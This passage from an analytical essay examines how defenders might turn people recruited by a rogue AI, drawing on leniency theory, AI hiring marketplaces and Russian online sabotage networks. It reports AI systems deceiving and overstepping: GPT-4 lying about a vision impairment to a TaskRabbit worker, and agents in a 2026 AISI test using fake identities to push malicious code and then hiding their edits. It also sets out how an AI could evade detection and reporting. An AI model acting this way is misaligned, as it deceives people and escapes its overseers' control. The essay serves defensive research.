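An AI's pieceworkers would have no such meeting. They don't know one another, so none of them can name the others or worry about who has already talked. The lack of ties that makes these recruits look easy to turn also removes one of the strongest reasons to defect, and it stops one confession from setting off the next. A courier could still fear that the police will trace a payment or obtain the handler's records, but that fear is weaker than the fear of someone who sees that an associate is missing from a meeting.

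Ordinary criminal groups find it hard to keep their members so far apart. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) analyses how sharing information within a group helps its members trust one another but makes the group more vulnerable to the police. An AI that pays for separate errands through a commercial platform could avoid much of this trade-off, because its workers need to trust only that they will be paid. The argument is weaker for larger jobs, because people who run a laboratory or a server business together have to share some information and so could turn one another in.

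Under the rule, threatening recruits with harsher punishment can discourage them from defecting. Each dollar added to *J* lowers the value of staying by *c* and the value of defecting by 1 − *a*, so a harsher punishment encourages defection only if the recruit thinks capture is more likely than a broken promise. The pieceworker with the poor offer sees a 5 percent chance of capture and a 50 percent chance of a broken promise. If the punishment doubles to 400, the value of staying falls from −5 to −15, but the value of defecting falls from −195 to −295. Acconcia and colleagues similarly derived that harsher sentences discourage cooperation when an amnesty is small compared with the chance of acquittal.

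This is a problem for Krook's proposal to make hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. The proposal is meant to stop AI crimes from going unpunished, and prosecutors would not have to prove intent. Such a law might persuade people to refuse suspicious jobs. But someone who had already done one would face a punishment that did not apply before, and if they doubted the amnesty, they would have more reason to stay silent.

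### What a better offer would change

The better offer works because it combines more trust in the amnesty, a lower chance of retaliation and a larger reward. If only trust rises, from 50 to 95 percent, defecting is still worth about −100. If only the chance of retaliation falls, from 20 to 2 percent, it is worth −105. With both changes but the old reward of $10,000, defecting is worth −10.5, which is still worse than the −5 from staying. Any reward above about $16,000 would then be enough. With neither change, the reward would have to exceed $390,000.

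Even the better offer beats staying by only $4,000. The worker stays if they think the amnesty has less than about a 93 percent chance of holding, if they put the chance of retaliation at 3 percent instead of 2, or if they believe the police have less than a 3 percent chance of catching them. Few people could estimate these risks that precisely. A frightened worker could easily overestimate the danger, and a single news story about a broken promise might persuade them to stay.

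The American cartel leniency policy is the best real example of an offer that worked poorly until it was improved. According to Hammond, the original 1978 version attracted about one application a year and uncovered no international cartels. In 1993 the Antitrust Division clarified how it would treat applicants and increased the incentives to confess. By the time of the speech, the application rate had risen nearly twentyfold, and the policy had broken dozens of large international cartels. Hammond was describing the division's own programme and had no comparison group, so the revision may not explain the whole rise.

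Companies are also unusually good at judging such offers, because they have lawyers who can study the terms and check how the authorities have treated other companies. A courier who earned $25 has neither advantage. In a slide presentation, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that leniency programmes suit cartels because an insider is needed to prove the offence and there are always others left to prosecute, and that such programmes "would make no sense for most other offenses". The first reason applies well to a rogue AI, but the second applies only if a recruit's information leads to other people or to servers that the defenders can shut down.

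A generous amnesty can also make crime more profitable for the boss. In the model of Acconcia and colleagues, a criminal who knows that he can later inform in exchange for leniency will accept lower pay. Piccolo and Immordino, in *Organised Crime, Insider Information and Optimal Leniency*, found that this effect can be strong enough to justify excluding some informants even when they have useful knowledge. For a mafia, the higher chance of convicting the boss compensates for the cheaper labour. But if defenders made the offer to a pieceworker who can't lead anyone to the AI, they would make the AI's labour cheaper and gain little in return, so they might reasonably decide against it. The effect may be small, however, since someone who already works for $25 and expects no trouble from the police can hardly be hired for much less.

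### What the rule leaves out

The rule covers only money, punishment and revenge, but some people would report a dangerous plot even at a loss. Conscience would probably lead more people to quit quietly than to defect. In the poor-offer case, quitting leaves the pieceworker only $5,000 worse off than staying, so mild guilt could be enough to make them stop. Reporting leaves them $190,000 worse off, and only a very strong sense of duty would outweigh that.

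Motives can also change how people respond to the same offer. *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors*, a survey study of former combatants in Colombia, found that people who had joined for ideological reasons were less likely to leave overall, but more likely to leave when their group departed from its principles. Political indoctrination and chances to loot both made defection less likely among those who had joined for money. A recruit who admires an AI might therefore ignore a reward but leave after discovering that the AI had lied, while a paid recruit might grow more loyal after months of friendly messages. An AI's recruits will differ from guerrillas in many ways, but the study is a reason not to give everyone the same *a*, *R* and *W*.

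The rule also omits fear of what the AI will do if it wins. Suppose a recruit believes the AI would then kill everyone, and values their own life at $10 million. If reporting one delivery reduces the chance of that outcome by one in 100,000, the benefit to the recruit is worth $100, far too little to affect the choice. If an insider's report would reduce it by one in 50, the benefit is $200,000, enough to make even the poor offer acceptable. These figures count only the recruit's own survival, and someone who also thinks of their children might act for a much smaller reduction in risk.

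The calculation is also different for people under threat. A blackmailed recruit may suffer the threatened harm whether they report the AI or just stop working for it, so the harm from quitting quietly is greater than *cJ*. When quitting is as dangerous as reporting, going to the police may be the better choice, provided they can limit the damage.

Most of the rule's terms don't apply to someone who has turned the job down, so a small reward or a little public spirit may be enough as long as the risk of retaliation seems low.

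Finally, the rule doesn't apply to recruits who know nothing, because they never weigh the two sides. No reward or promise of protection can persuade someone to defect if they think they are renting a storage unit for a film company. A public warning might make such a worker wonder about the job, but they would learn at the same moment that they could help the police and that they might be in trouble themselves.

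## Whether recruits would know whom they serve

A man who thinks he collects parcels for a courier firm would not know that an amnesty for people who had helped a rogue AI applied to him. Human handlers already exploit this kind of ignorance, and some of the saboteurs Russian intelligence services have hired online did not know who was behind the work.

To realise that the amnesty applied to them, recruits would have to know both that the client was an AI and that nobody had authorised it to give such orders. A recruit who knew only that it was an AI could assume that it belonged to an ordinary company.

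The takeover stories can't show how often recruits would know whom they serve, but AI systems have already dealt with strangers in a few real cases, sometimes openly and sometimes under a false identity.

### The TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case is a test of GPT-4 that OpenAI described when it released the model in 2023. In the test, GPT-4 dealt with a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Testers from the non-profit Alignment Research Center gave the model a TaskRabbit account, a debit card with $250 on it and the false name Mary Brown. They told it to hire someone to open an account at 2Captcha, a paid service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

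The worker opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it met a CAPTCHA, so it sent the worker a screenshot and got the answer. A second puzzle then appeared, and the worker jokingly asked whether the client was a robot that couldn't solve it. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the second puzzle too.

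The early press coverage left out how much help the model had. Cox, in *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker*, quoted OpenAI's short description, which ends with the worker providing the results. The testers later published a transcript, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows that a researcher did all the typing and clicking for the model, although the model came up with the excuse about eyesight itself. When the model proposed handing the first CAPTCHA to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that idea with a hint that the worker could solve it. The second answer arrived too late to use, and the researcher stopped there.

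The worker had guessed the truth, but could only check it by asking the client, who lied. One person's reaction doesn't show how many others would accept such an excuse. Still, the job plainly involved helping a stranger past a test designed to stop machines, and no lie about the client could hide that, so a worker who knew to treat it as a warning sign would not have needed an honest answer.

### Fake identities and a maintainer who refused

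In July 2026, AI agents pressured strangers without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed the events in August. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

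In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. It then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

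AISI warns against reading too much into this. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, a combination that isn't available to the public. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it had to exceed its scope to solve the challenge, although it also misbehaved when the instructions were sufficient. AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. It found no resulting harm and no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

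If the maintainer had given in, they would have become an unwitting recruit, helping an AI while believing they were dealing with other programmers. They avoided this without having to work out who was behind the request, because the code was bad. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. Both could inspect what the agent wanted them to accept, whereas a courier with a sealed parcel has much less information to judge by.

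AISI's security staff found the agent because they noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The refusal did not lead them to it. Outside a test, nobody would be watching the AI's machine this way, so defenders would depend more on people reporting the requests they refused.

### Hiring in the open

A rogue AI might not need to pretend to be human. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, opened on February 1, 2026. Its founders built it in a day and a half with the help of AI, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. An agent connects to the site through a software interface and either searches workers' profiles or posts a task with a price, a place and the proof it wants, such as a photo. The agent can choose among the people who apply, and the site holds the money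 until the client approves the proof. RentAHuman advertises with the slogan "Give your AI a body", so anyone who signs up has good reason to know that the client may be an AI.

Recruits often can't tell whether a particular client is an AI. Of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected in February, 99 had come through the site's channels for software, yet the site labelled the client as "human" in all 99. One account had posted under three names, "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Labels were slightly more informative in a later audit. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 tasks that were online on May 31, at least 778 of them from RentAHuman. Of these 779 tasks, 72 carried a label for an agent or bot and 676 a label for a human. The labels come from users or the platform and don't prove who controlled a task.

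Clients often want to know much more about the workers, and 241 of the 779 tasks (about 31 percent) required proof of identity. Three quarters of the tasks with an agent or bot label involved acting in the physical world, compared with 45 percent of those with a human label. That fits the idea that AIs hire people mainly for what software can't do. But the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and YeckehZaare does not regard the difference as confirmed.

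Far more people have signed up than have found work. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening and had more than 787,000 profiles by early December. But when Mehta and Deshkumar took their sample, clients had filled less than 3 percent of the 12,049 places on offer, though the researchers' figures differ on the exact share. Of 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot as proof, and never heard back. By the end of May, 404 of the 779 tasks in the later audit were marked "cancelled", though the listings don't show why.

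Reporters found much the same. Within a week of the launch, people looking for remote work had filled the board meant for AI agents with advertisements for themselves, according to Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going*. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, asked for $5 an hour and got no offers. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, Rogers then applied for jobs, and an AI agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When he hesitated, the agent sent ten messages in 24 hours and followed up by email. Rogers earned nothing in two days of looking for work.

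RentAHuman therefore shows that plenty of people are willing to work for an AI, but not yet that an AI could use the site to run a reliable workforce. Even their willingness is hard to interpret, because they chose to join a site that advertises AI clients and presumably expected those clients to be working for someone respectable.

A rogue AI could exploit that assumption. The TaskRabbit worker and the software maintainer were dealing with false identities, which a careful person might detect. On an open marketplace, an AI could admit to being an AI and leave workers to assume that a company was behind it. The tasks would not necessarily expose it. In one series of listings from February, workers had to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to a web address. In another, an agent was hiring someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with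 a cold soft drink. Both tasks look harmless, and the workers could not have known what the client would do with the results.

As more legitimate agents hire people, having an AI as a client will seem less unusual. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, lists informed consent to working for such clients among the questions that still need research. Disclosing that a client is an AI would help defenders more if the disclosure also named the person or company responsible for it, because a rogue AI would then have to invent one or falsely name a real one.

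A drawback of open hiring for the AI is that the marketplace records which account posted each job, who did it and how the money moved. An AI that recruits people one at a time through private messages leaves less of this information in one place.

### What the law makes of people who don't know

An unwitting recruit may not need an amnesty, because for most serious offences prosecutors have to prove that the accused knew or intended something. The errand-runners in Krook's imagined terrorist attack lack that knowledge, so the law would treat them as innocent agents.

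The English case of R v Michael, from 1840, is a standard example. A mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where a small boy found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, while the nurse and the boy were innocent. If a rogue AI took the mother's place, the people it had deceived would still be innocent, but there might be nobody to convict, since no court can try an AI.

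This mostly helps defenders who want information, because an innocent courier needs no pardon. But the courier may not know that, and may expect trouble from the police after hearing what was in the parcels. They need a clear assurance that they have committed no crime, which is easier to give than an amnesty.

The law is less forgiving of wilful ignorance, which American courts call wilful blindness. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law and set two conditions. The accused must believe that a fact very probably exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Being careless, or even reckless, is not enough.

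An earlier American case, United States v. Jewell (1976), involved someone much like an AI's courier. A stranger in Mexico offered Jewell $100 to drive a car across the border with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell admitted noticing the compartment but claimed not to know what was inside. The appeals court upheld the conviction because a jury could find that the ignorance was deliberate.

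Unlike Jewell, the TaskRabbit worker asked a direct question. A recruit who asks and gets a plausible lie has a fairly good defence, so a handler that lies convincingly protects its recruits from conviction as well as keeping them at work. A recruit who strongly suspects the truth and decides not to ask has a weaker defence, and may need an amnesty.

Learning the truth does not make a worker's earlier innocent work criminal, but a worker who knowingly carries on can no longer claim to be an innocent agent. Workers who learn the truth therefore have a strong legal reason to stop, but much less legal reason to report, unless they believe the police will accept that they didn't know before.

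### Why an unwitting worker might be the easiest to turn

An optimist could argue that recruits' ignorance helps defenders as much as it helps the AI. Someone who thinks they work for a courier firm has no loyalty to a rogue AI, has not accepted its aims, and may be horrified to learn of them. On this view, defenders could get such recruits to defect just by telling them what they have been doing.

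The rule from the previous section gives this argument some support. For the pieceworker with the poor offer, reporting was worth −$195,000, partly because they feared punishment if the authorities broke their promise. If the worker has committed no crime and knows it, reporting is worth −$95,000, almost entirely because of the fear of revenge. Now suppose the worker thinks they are reporting a dishonest courier firm, and puts the chance of revenge at one in 1,000 instead of one in five. Reporting is then worth $4,500, far more than another $25 errand. These figures are also invented, but they show that an innocent worker may need neither a trustworthy amnesty nor a large reward.

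They also suggest that defenders might get more reports by telling people less, since a warning about dishonest delivery jobs would frighten fewer people than one about a machine that might be reading their messages. Withholding that information would be hard to justify, though, if the danger to those who reported were real. No one has tested whether people who would tolerate a crooked human client would change their minds on learning that the client was a rogue AI.

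Warnings about the kind of task are also harder for a handler to get around, because it can lie about who it is and why it wants something done, but it has to tell the worker what to do. A public notice could ask people to report any client who wants them to pass an anti-bot test, open accounts in their own name, or rent property for someone they have never met. Police already issue similar warnings about money muling, in which criminals pay people to move stolen money through their bank accounts.

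Some suspicious jobs are easy to recognise. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that look for signs such as requests to create accounts, shared passwords, demands for confidentiality, and attempts to move the conversation off the site. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, 51 of which the researchers had classed as abuse. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, since the researchers wrote them after labelling this set. They also note that a more sophisticated client could reword its requests.

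The main problem with warning the whole public would be false alarms. Suppose a site carries a million honest jobs a month and 100 jobs for a rogue AI, and that the warning fits 80 of the 100. The screening rules wrongly flagged one of the 252 listings that the researchers had not classed as abuse, or about 0.4 percent. If the warning had the same error rate and everyone reported the jobs that fit it, defenders would get about 4,000 false reports a month along with the 80 true ones, so about one report in 50 would be right. Police could handle that, but worried people are less precise than a screening rule. If the warning seemed to fit 5 percent of honest jobs, only about one report in 600 would be right.

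A narrower warning would produce fewer false reports, but the AI could read the warning too and evade it more easily. For example, it could ask for a backpack or a photograph of a gate instead of accounts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that marketplaces need filters that can judge combinations of steps that each look harmless. A worker who sees only one step can't judge the combination, but the marketplace can if the AI has not spread its errands over many accounts and sites.

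Notifying individual workers about the specific jobs they did would avoid much of this trouble. After the July incident, AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to notify the users the agent had interacted with. Once defenders had identified one of the AI's accounts, a hiring site could likewise write to everyone who had worked for that account. The message could name the job and the date, explain that the client was not what it seemed, and ask for any messages or addresses the worker had kept. Changing its display name would not help the AI, because the site would search by account.

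This would partly make up for the isolation that keeps pieceworkers from naming or influencing one another. One person's report could lead defenders to an account, and through it to fifty people who had never met. But AISI had an unusual advantage, because it was running the agent on its own systems and could read everything the agent had done. Defenders facing an escaped AI would need a first lead from outside, such as a report from someone who had refused a strange request, and they would need the site to keep good records and cooperate quickly.

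Some recruits who received such a message would not reply, because they were embarrassed, thought it was a fraud, or needed the next payment too much to stop working.

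## Saboteurs hired online by Russian services as the nearest existing test

Since 2022, Russian intelligence services have used the internet to hire strangers in Ukraine and the countries that support it to start fires, carry parcels and photograph military sites. These recruits resemble an AI's recruits more closely than insurgents or mafiosi do. A Viet Cong guerrilla lived and fought beside the other members of his cell, and a mafioso could usually identify his boss. An online saboteur gets a message from someone they will probably never meet, does a task for a fee, and often doesn't know who wanted it done. The saboteur might never notice if software were writing the messages instead of an intelligence officer.

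### Applying for the job

*'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* (2024), an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and four other newsrooms, shows how the hiring works. Reporters invented Valeri Ivanov, a 26-year-old Russian-speaking Estonian who worked part-time as a land surveyor and wanted extra income. They gave him a family, hobbies, a social media profile and a fake identity document. In July 2024 they wrote as Ivanov to "Privet Bot" ("Hi Bot"), an account on the messaging app Telegram. A channel associated with the Wagner mercenary group had advertised the account to its 550,000 subscribers at least eight times in a year.

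Despite the name, a person seems to have written most of the replies. Ivanov chose his language and country from automatic menus, and then the recruiter asked his date of birth, what military experience he had and whether he had ever killed anyone. When Ivanov said he was alone, the recruiter replied that this was a pity, because a group could do more. He offered $10,000 or more per mission, paid afterwards in cryptocurrency, for burning military equipment or committing murder, but first he wanted a video of Ivanov practising with a petrol bomb. When Ivanov asked for the address of a target, the recruiter told him to suggest one himself.

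Nobody has linked this account to a particular attack. The reporters showed the conversation to officials from five security agencies, four of which said it closely resembled cases they had seen. A source at a German agency said such agents often can't tell whether they are working for organised crime or a secret service, because so many middlemen are involved. An Estonian security expert called the method "trash fishing", since few people take the bait but trying costs almost nothing.

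Recruiters who work this way can't be very choosy. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, published in January 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, draws on a workshop whose participants had also posed as recruits. The recruiters asked them for a copy of a passport or a few basic details, checked nothing, and gave them a list of tasks to choose from.

Defenders could exploit the same weakness in an AI's hiring. A police officer posing as a willing courier can learn the handler's account name, the kind of task on offer and perhaps the method of payment, without persuading any recruit to defect. An AI could check documents more carefully than Ivanov's recruiter did, but the more checks it makes, the fewer people it can hire quickly.

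### Who takes the work

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, keep a joint count of the attacks outside Ukraine. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, including 31 in Poland and 20 in France. It identifies 172 perpetrators, about 95 percent of whom had no formal connection to Russian intelligence. Money was the most important motive. Recruiters often began by offering a simple job for a very small sum, then offered harder, better-paid ones, in some cases a major arson or bombing.

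This group includes several of the kinds of recruit found in takeover scenarios. Twenty-five of the 172 were 21 or younger, and 11 of those were under 18. Recruiters approached them on TikTok and Telegram under false pretences, sometimes presenting the tasks as a game, and many never learned who the client was. These young people most closely resemble unwitting recruits. The 44 people with criminal records, along with many indebted or unemployed migrants from former Soviet countries, look more like paid accomplices.

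Another 26 people openly supported the Kremlin, and all but one knew they were working for Russian intelligence. Most still accepted money. They often received several thousand euros, apparently because they were willing to attempt more ambitious attacks. People who admire a rogue AI might also want to be paid.

Some recruits believed in a different cause. After one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the target house. Anyone who accepted would have been serving Russia under a false flag. A rogue AI could recruit from almost any angry group this way without mentioning AI.

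These saboteurs were less isolated than the AI's pieceworkers described earlier, since roughly 90 percent of the 172 acted with at least one other person, and friends often recruited the young ones. An arrested saboteur therefore usually has an accomplice to name, who might also talk to investigators first. Setting fire to a warehouse may require a driver and a lookout, while one person can rent a server alone. Groups may also be easier to catch than people acting alone, so the 90 percent figure may overstate how many saboteurs work with others.

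The pay varies widely. According to RUSI, recruiters have offered a few dollars for spraying graffiti, $400 for putting up a camera and as much as $10,000 for a killing. One workshop participant said recruiters often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they offer people in Western Europe. Several saboteurs received nothing. The 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA shop in Lithuania in 2024 got a used vehicle, but not the promised €10,000.

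Recruits cheated of their pay have a grievance that defenders could use, and they have no further payments to lose by talking. But a rogue AI with plenty of money could avoid this grievance by paying promptly. Workers who trust a client to pay also have less reason to ask who the client is.

### Whether the agents are disposable

How much a saboteur can reveal depends partly on whether handlers use them more than once. In *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, Schuurman (2026) examined 145 people involved in sabotage, arson and similar operations. More than a third had taken part in several operations, and more than a quarter had worked in several countries. They were mostly men, typically in their mid-thirties, and Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians were overrepresented.

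Schuurman, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, also used social network analysis, which maps who deals with whom, and found that the networks were steeply hierarchical and compartmentalised. Intelligence officers work through handlers and intermediaries so that someone at the bottom can't easily expose them. But the officers don't always follow their own rules, and their lapses sometimes leave a direct link between a saboteur and a Russian service.

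Researchers disagree about whether to call these recruits "disposable". Schuurman (2025) used the term, which had become common in the press, in *Russia's disposable agents*, an earlier draft based on 127 cases, but dropped it in the published article, *Russia's low-level agents*. Riehle (2026), in *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works*, objects to the term on historical grounds. Soviet services recruited many untrained people and gave harder assignments to those who did well. They never intended to discard agents, because every arrest wasted effort and taught the other side about their methods. Riehle worries that police who think of low-level agents as disposable will overlook the ones who are moving up.

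Others defend the term. In RUSI's *‘Disposable’ operatives for hire are a new menace for western countries* (2026), a commentator calls the agents "cannon fodder". In Counter Extremism Project's *Low-level agents in Germany* (2025), Hans-Jakob Schindler, the head of an organisation that studies extremism, similarly describes people hired for a single purpose who understand little about Russian intelligence.

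Calling an agent "disposable" can mean that the handler is willing to lose the agent or that the handler won't use the agent again. Much of the disagreement disappears once these meanings are separated, because a handler can be willing to lose an agent and still be glad to reuse them. Shields takes roughly this position in *Russia's "Disposable" Agents*, describing the agents as expendable and easy to replace but noting that Moscow reuses the effective ones.

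The share of reused agents in Schuurman's data may be too high, because people who do more jobs have more chances to get caught. Suppose the authorities have a 10 percent chance of identifying an agent after each job. Someone who does three jobs has a 27 percent chance of entering the data, compared with 10 percent for someone who does one. If 35 percent of the known agents had done three jobs and the rest only one, the true share of three-job agents would be about 17 percent. The share in the data could also be too low, since the agents who worry Riehle most are those skilled enough never to appear in it.

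Reusing a saboteur makes their defection more valuable but harder to arrange. Someone who has done five jobs has seen more accounts, payments and perhaps colleagues than someone who has done one, but needs a pardon for five crimes. Under the gradual escalation that ICCT describes, defenders have a short period when a recruit has done only something minor, such as photographing a depot, and would need little leniency to come forward. An AI that promoted its best couriers would create the same opportunity. It could avoid this by using each courier only once, but it would then give up experienced workers.

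### Ukraine's reporting chatbot

Ukraine's main defence is to get people to report recruitment offers before they accept them. In December 2024 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched a Telegram chatbot named after its campaign against recruitment by the FSB, a Russian intelligence service. According to the SBU's *‘Burn the FSB-man’*, the chatbot asks which app or social network the recruiter used, what target they proposed, and their phone number or nickname. The SBU chose Telegram because Russian recruiters use it most.

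These are reports of recruitment approaches. The SBU received about fifty in the first few days, according to dev.ua's *Fifty appeals were received by the SBU in a few days*. The total had passed 5,000 by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts*. In February 2026, LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* cited a figure of more than 18,000 from Olena Semykina, an adviser to the head of the SBU.

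The SBU's annual report, *Звіт про діяльність СБУ 2025* (2026), gives 13,398 messages for 2025, or about 1,100 a month. To pass 18,000 by February, the chatbot would have had to receive over 4,000 more in at most two months. Either messages arrived roughly twice as fast early in 2026 or the two totals cover different things.

Officers from the SBU and the juvenile police give talks in schools and universities and hand out phone numbers that students can call at any hour. A few days after a talk in the Ternopil region, a student told a juvenile police officer that someone had tried to recruit her. According to Semykina, the student's report prevented a crime and allowed the authorities to identify the handler.

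Ukraine mainly warns people about the tasks they might be asked to do, and defenders against a rogue AI could do the same. The SBU's *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’* asks the public to report strangers who offer easy money or want them to deliver an unknown parcel, photograph a building or buy certain materials from a construction shop.

Ukraine's experience also gives some idea of how many messages defenders would have to sort through. In 2025 the SBU received 73,659 emails at its public address and passed 6,983 of them, just under one in ten, to its operational units. The emails covered everything from espionage to corruption, so the share passed on is a poor measure of how accurate recruitment reports are. Still, the SBU's experience shows that a state with enough staff can cope with a channel in which most messages are of no use.

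Russian services have also counterfeited the reporting channel. The SBU's *SSU warns how to avoid fake pages of Burn the FSB-man chatbot* describes copies whose addresses differ from the real one by a few characters. According to Zoria (2026), in *Russia is stepping up fake Ukrainian government pages as bait*, the SBU warned in September 2026 that Russia was also making more fake pages of Ukrainian government bodies, and that these pages collect subscribers' data. Someone who reports to a counterfeit chatbot reveals to the handler that they have refused and are willing to inform. A rogue AI could produce thousands of such copies, so defenders would need a reporting channel that people could also reach by phone or in person.

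Other countries have relied more on general warnings. In September 2025 Germany launched a campaign with the slogan "Don't Become a Disposable Agent", which appeals to potential recruits' self-interest by warning that their handler will discard them. In November 2025, after an explosion on the railway between Warsaw and Lublin, the Polish government announced plans for an app that would let citizens report suspicious activity. RUSI recommends also rewarding people who report recruitment attempts.

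Defenders have also missed easier steps. After journalists asked about the channels advertising Privet Bot, Telegram blocked them for many users in the EU. The company said no EU authority had ever reported the channels through the official route.

### What the totals cannot show

Nobody knows how many people received an offer and stayed silent, so the published figures don't show what share reported one. Even if each of the 18,000 messages came from a different person, the share could be half, if Russian recruiters approached 36,000 people, or one in 50, if they approached 900,000. The 18,000 messages may also include several reports about the same recruiter, hoaxes, and reports from people who were never going to accept.

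The number of attacks doesn't show whether the chatbot worked either. In 2025, the chatbot's first full year, the SBU recorded 870 acts of sabotage and terrorism, almost a third more than in 2024, but there might have been even more without the chatbot. The SBU also stopped 262 attacks during preparation, but it doesn't say how many of those cases began with a message from the public.

In a 2026 appeal, the SBU counted more than 300 attacks so far that year and said that it and the police had solved 249 cases and prevented 84. If the prevented attacks are part of the total, they stopped at most 28 percent, compared with 30 percent in 2025. These figures show no sign that the large number of reports has raised the share of attacks that the SBU prevents, although more determined recruiting could have offset the effect of better reporting.

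Even a low rate of reporting can damage a recruiter who sends out many offers. If one account contacts 200 people and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 98 percent. The recruiter can open another account, but has to find an audience again and may lose the people who were about to accept. An AI that advertised widely would run the same risk. It could reduce the risk by approaching only a few people it had studied carefully, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, but would then have fewer candidates.

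The share of solved cases matters more to people who have already accepted a job. According to the 2026 figures, Ukrainian investigators have solved up to four in five attacks. In the earlier invented example, the mafia insider talked once he put his chance of capture above 41 percent, so a Ukrainian saboteur who knew the official figure might have good reason to come forward. The risk looks smaller elsewhere. According to ICCT, German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 but rarely identified the perpetrators. An AI's couriers would probably have even less to fear, because their jobs may leave no physical damage to investigate.

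### People who had already done a job

Reports of recruitment attempts show that many people will inform on a stranger who has tried to hire them. They are much weaker evidence about defection, because a saboteur who comes forward after a job has to admit to a crime. Semykina has warned that carrying out a Russian plan is treason, punishable by up to 15 years or life in prison. This warning may well discourage people from accepting, but it can also frighten someone who has already burned a car into staying quiet, even where the law spares those who confess in time.

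The public figures don't separately count people who came forward after a job. By April 2025 Ukraine had detained more than 600 people over 18 months, but that total doesn't show whether any had turned themselves in. The closest category in the SBU's annual report is "offers of cooperation with the SBU", with 58 recorded. These could have come from repentant saboteurs or from ordinary citizens who wanted to help.

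The lack of a public count is only weak evidence that such defections are rare. If a saboteur changes sides and stays in contact with the handler, the police have good reason to keep it secret. Many incidents also become public only when an investigation ends. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT and GLOBSEC added in their latest update, 29 dated from before the second half of 2025.

Some better-documented cases of recruits who changed sides come from the Cold War. Riehle describes how Soviet services recruited Japanese prisoners of war, gave them ideological training and sent them home, where they reported by radio. The US Army's Counterintelligence Corps found out and set up Project STITCH to interview returning prisoners and turn some of them against their handlers. One returnee, Mitsuhashi Masao, became an American double agent. Another, Masaji Shii, got a job as a linguist with the Corps and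 did it serious damage as a Soviet agent.

The Americans worked out which group was likely to contain Soviet agents and questioned its members without waiting for recruits to come forward. A hiring website could similarly contact everyone who had worked for a suspicious account. Shii's case shows that interviews can miss the most dangerous person in the group. We can't tell from a handful of stories how often the method worked, and captives whom the Soviets had recruited in a prison camp may have been easier to turn than volunteers.

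According to Riehle, some West Germans recruited by Soviet services also disappeared once they got home. Moscow sent undercover officers to find them and put them back to work. Russian handlers have sometimes gone further and blown up their own couriers. A rogue AI would have no officers to send, but it might hire someone to look for a missing recruit, or threaten to reveal what the recruit had done.

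Some recruits may not believe defenders who tell them the truth. A retired soldier in Ukraine believed his Russian handler's claim that he was working for the SBU. When the real SBU detained him, Semykina recalled, he could not believe that he hadn't been serving his own country. A courier who received an official message about a rogue AI might react the same way, especially if the handler had warned him to expect one.

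Defenders can sometimes use a recruit without the recruit's agreement. In 2018, the FSB recruited a senior officer in the SBU's Anti-Terrorist Center. According to Euromaidan Press, the SBU used him against Russian intelligence without his knowledge before arresting him. This approach requires no amnesty, but defenders must first find the recruit and then control what the recruit sees.

### How an AI's network would differ

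Ukraine can appeal to anger at an invader. The SBU's *SSU conducts information campaign ‘Burn the FSB-man’ to counteract recruitment of youth* gives the slogan "Don't burn your own! 'Burn' the enemy!", which makes sense to people whose cities Russia is bombing. A rogue AI might have done no visible harm when it began to hire, and many of its recruits would use other AI systems every day without trouble, so defenders would first have to persuade the public that this system was an enemy. Germany's slogan would be easier to adapt, because anyone can understand the danger of working for a client who doesn't care what happens to them.

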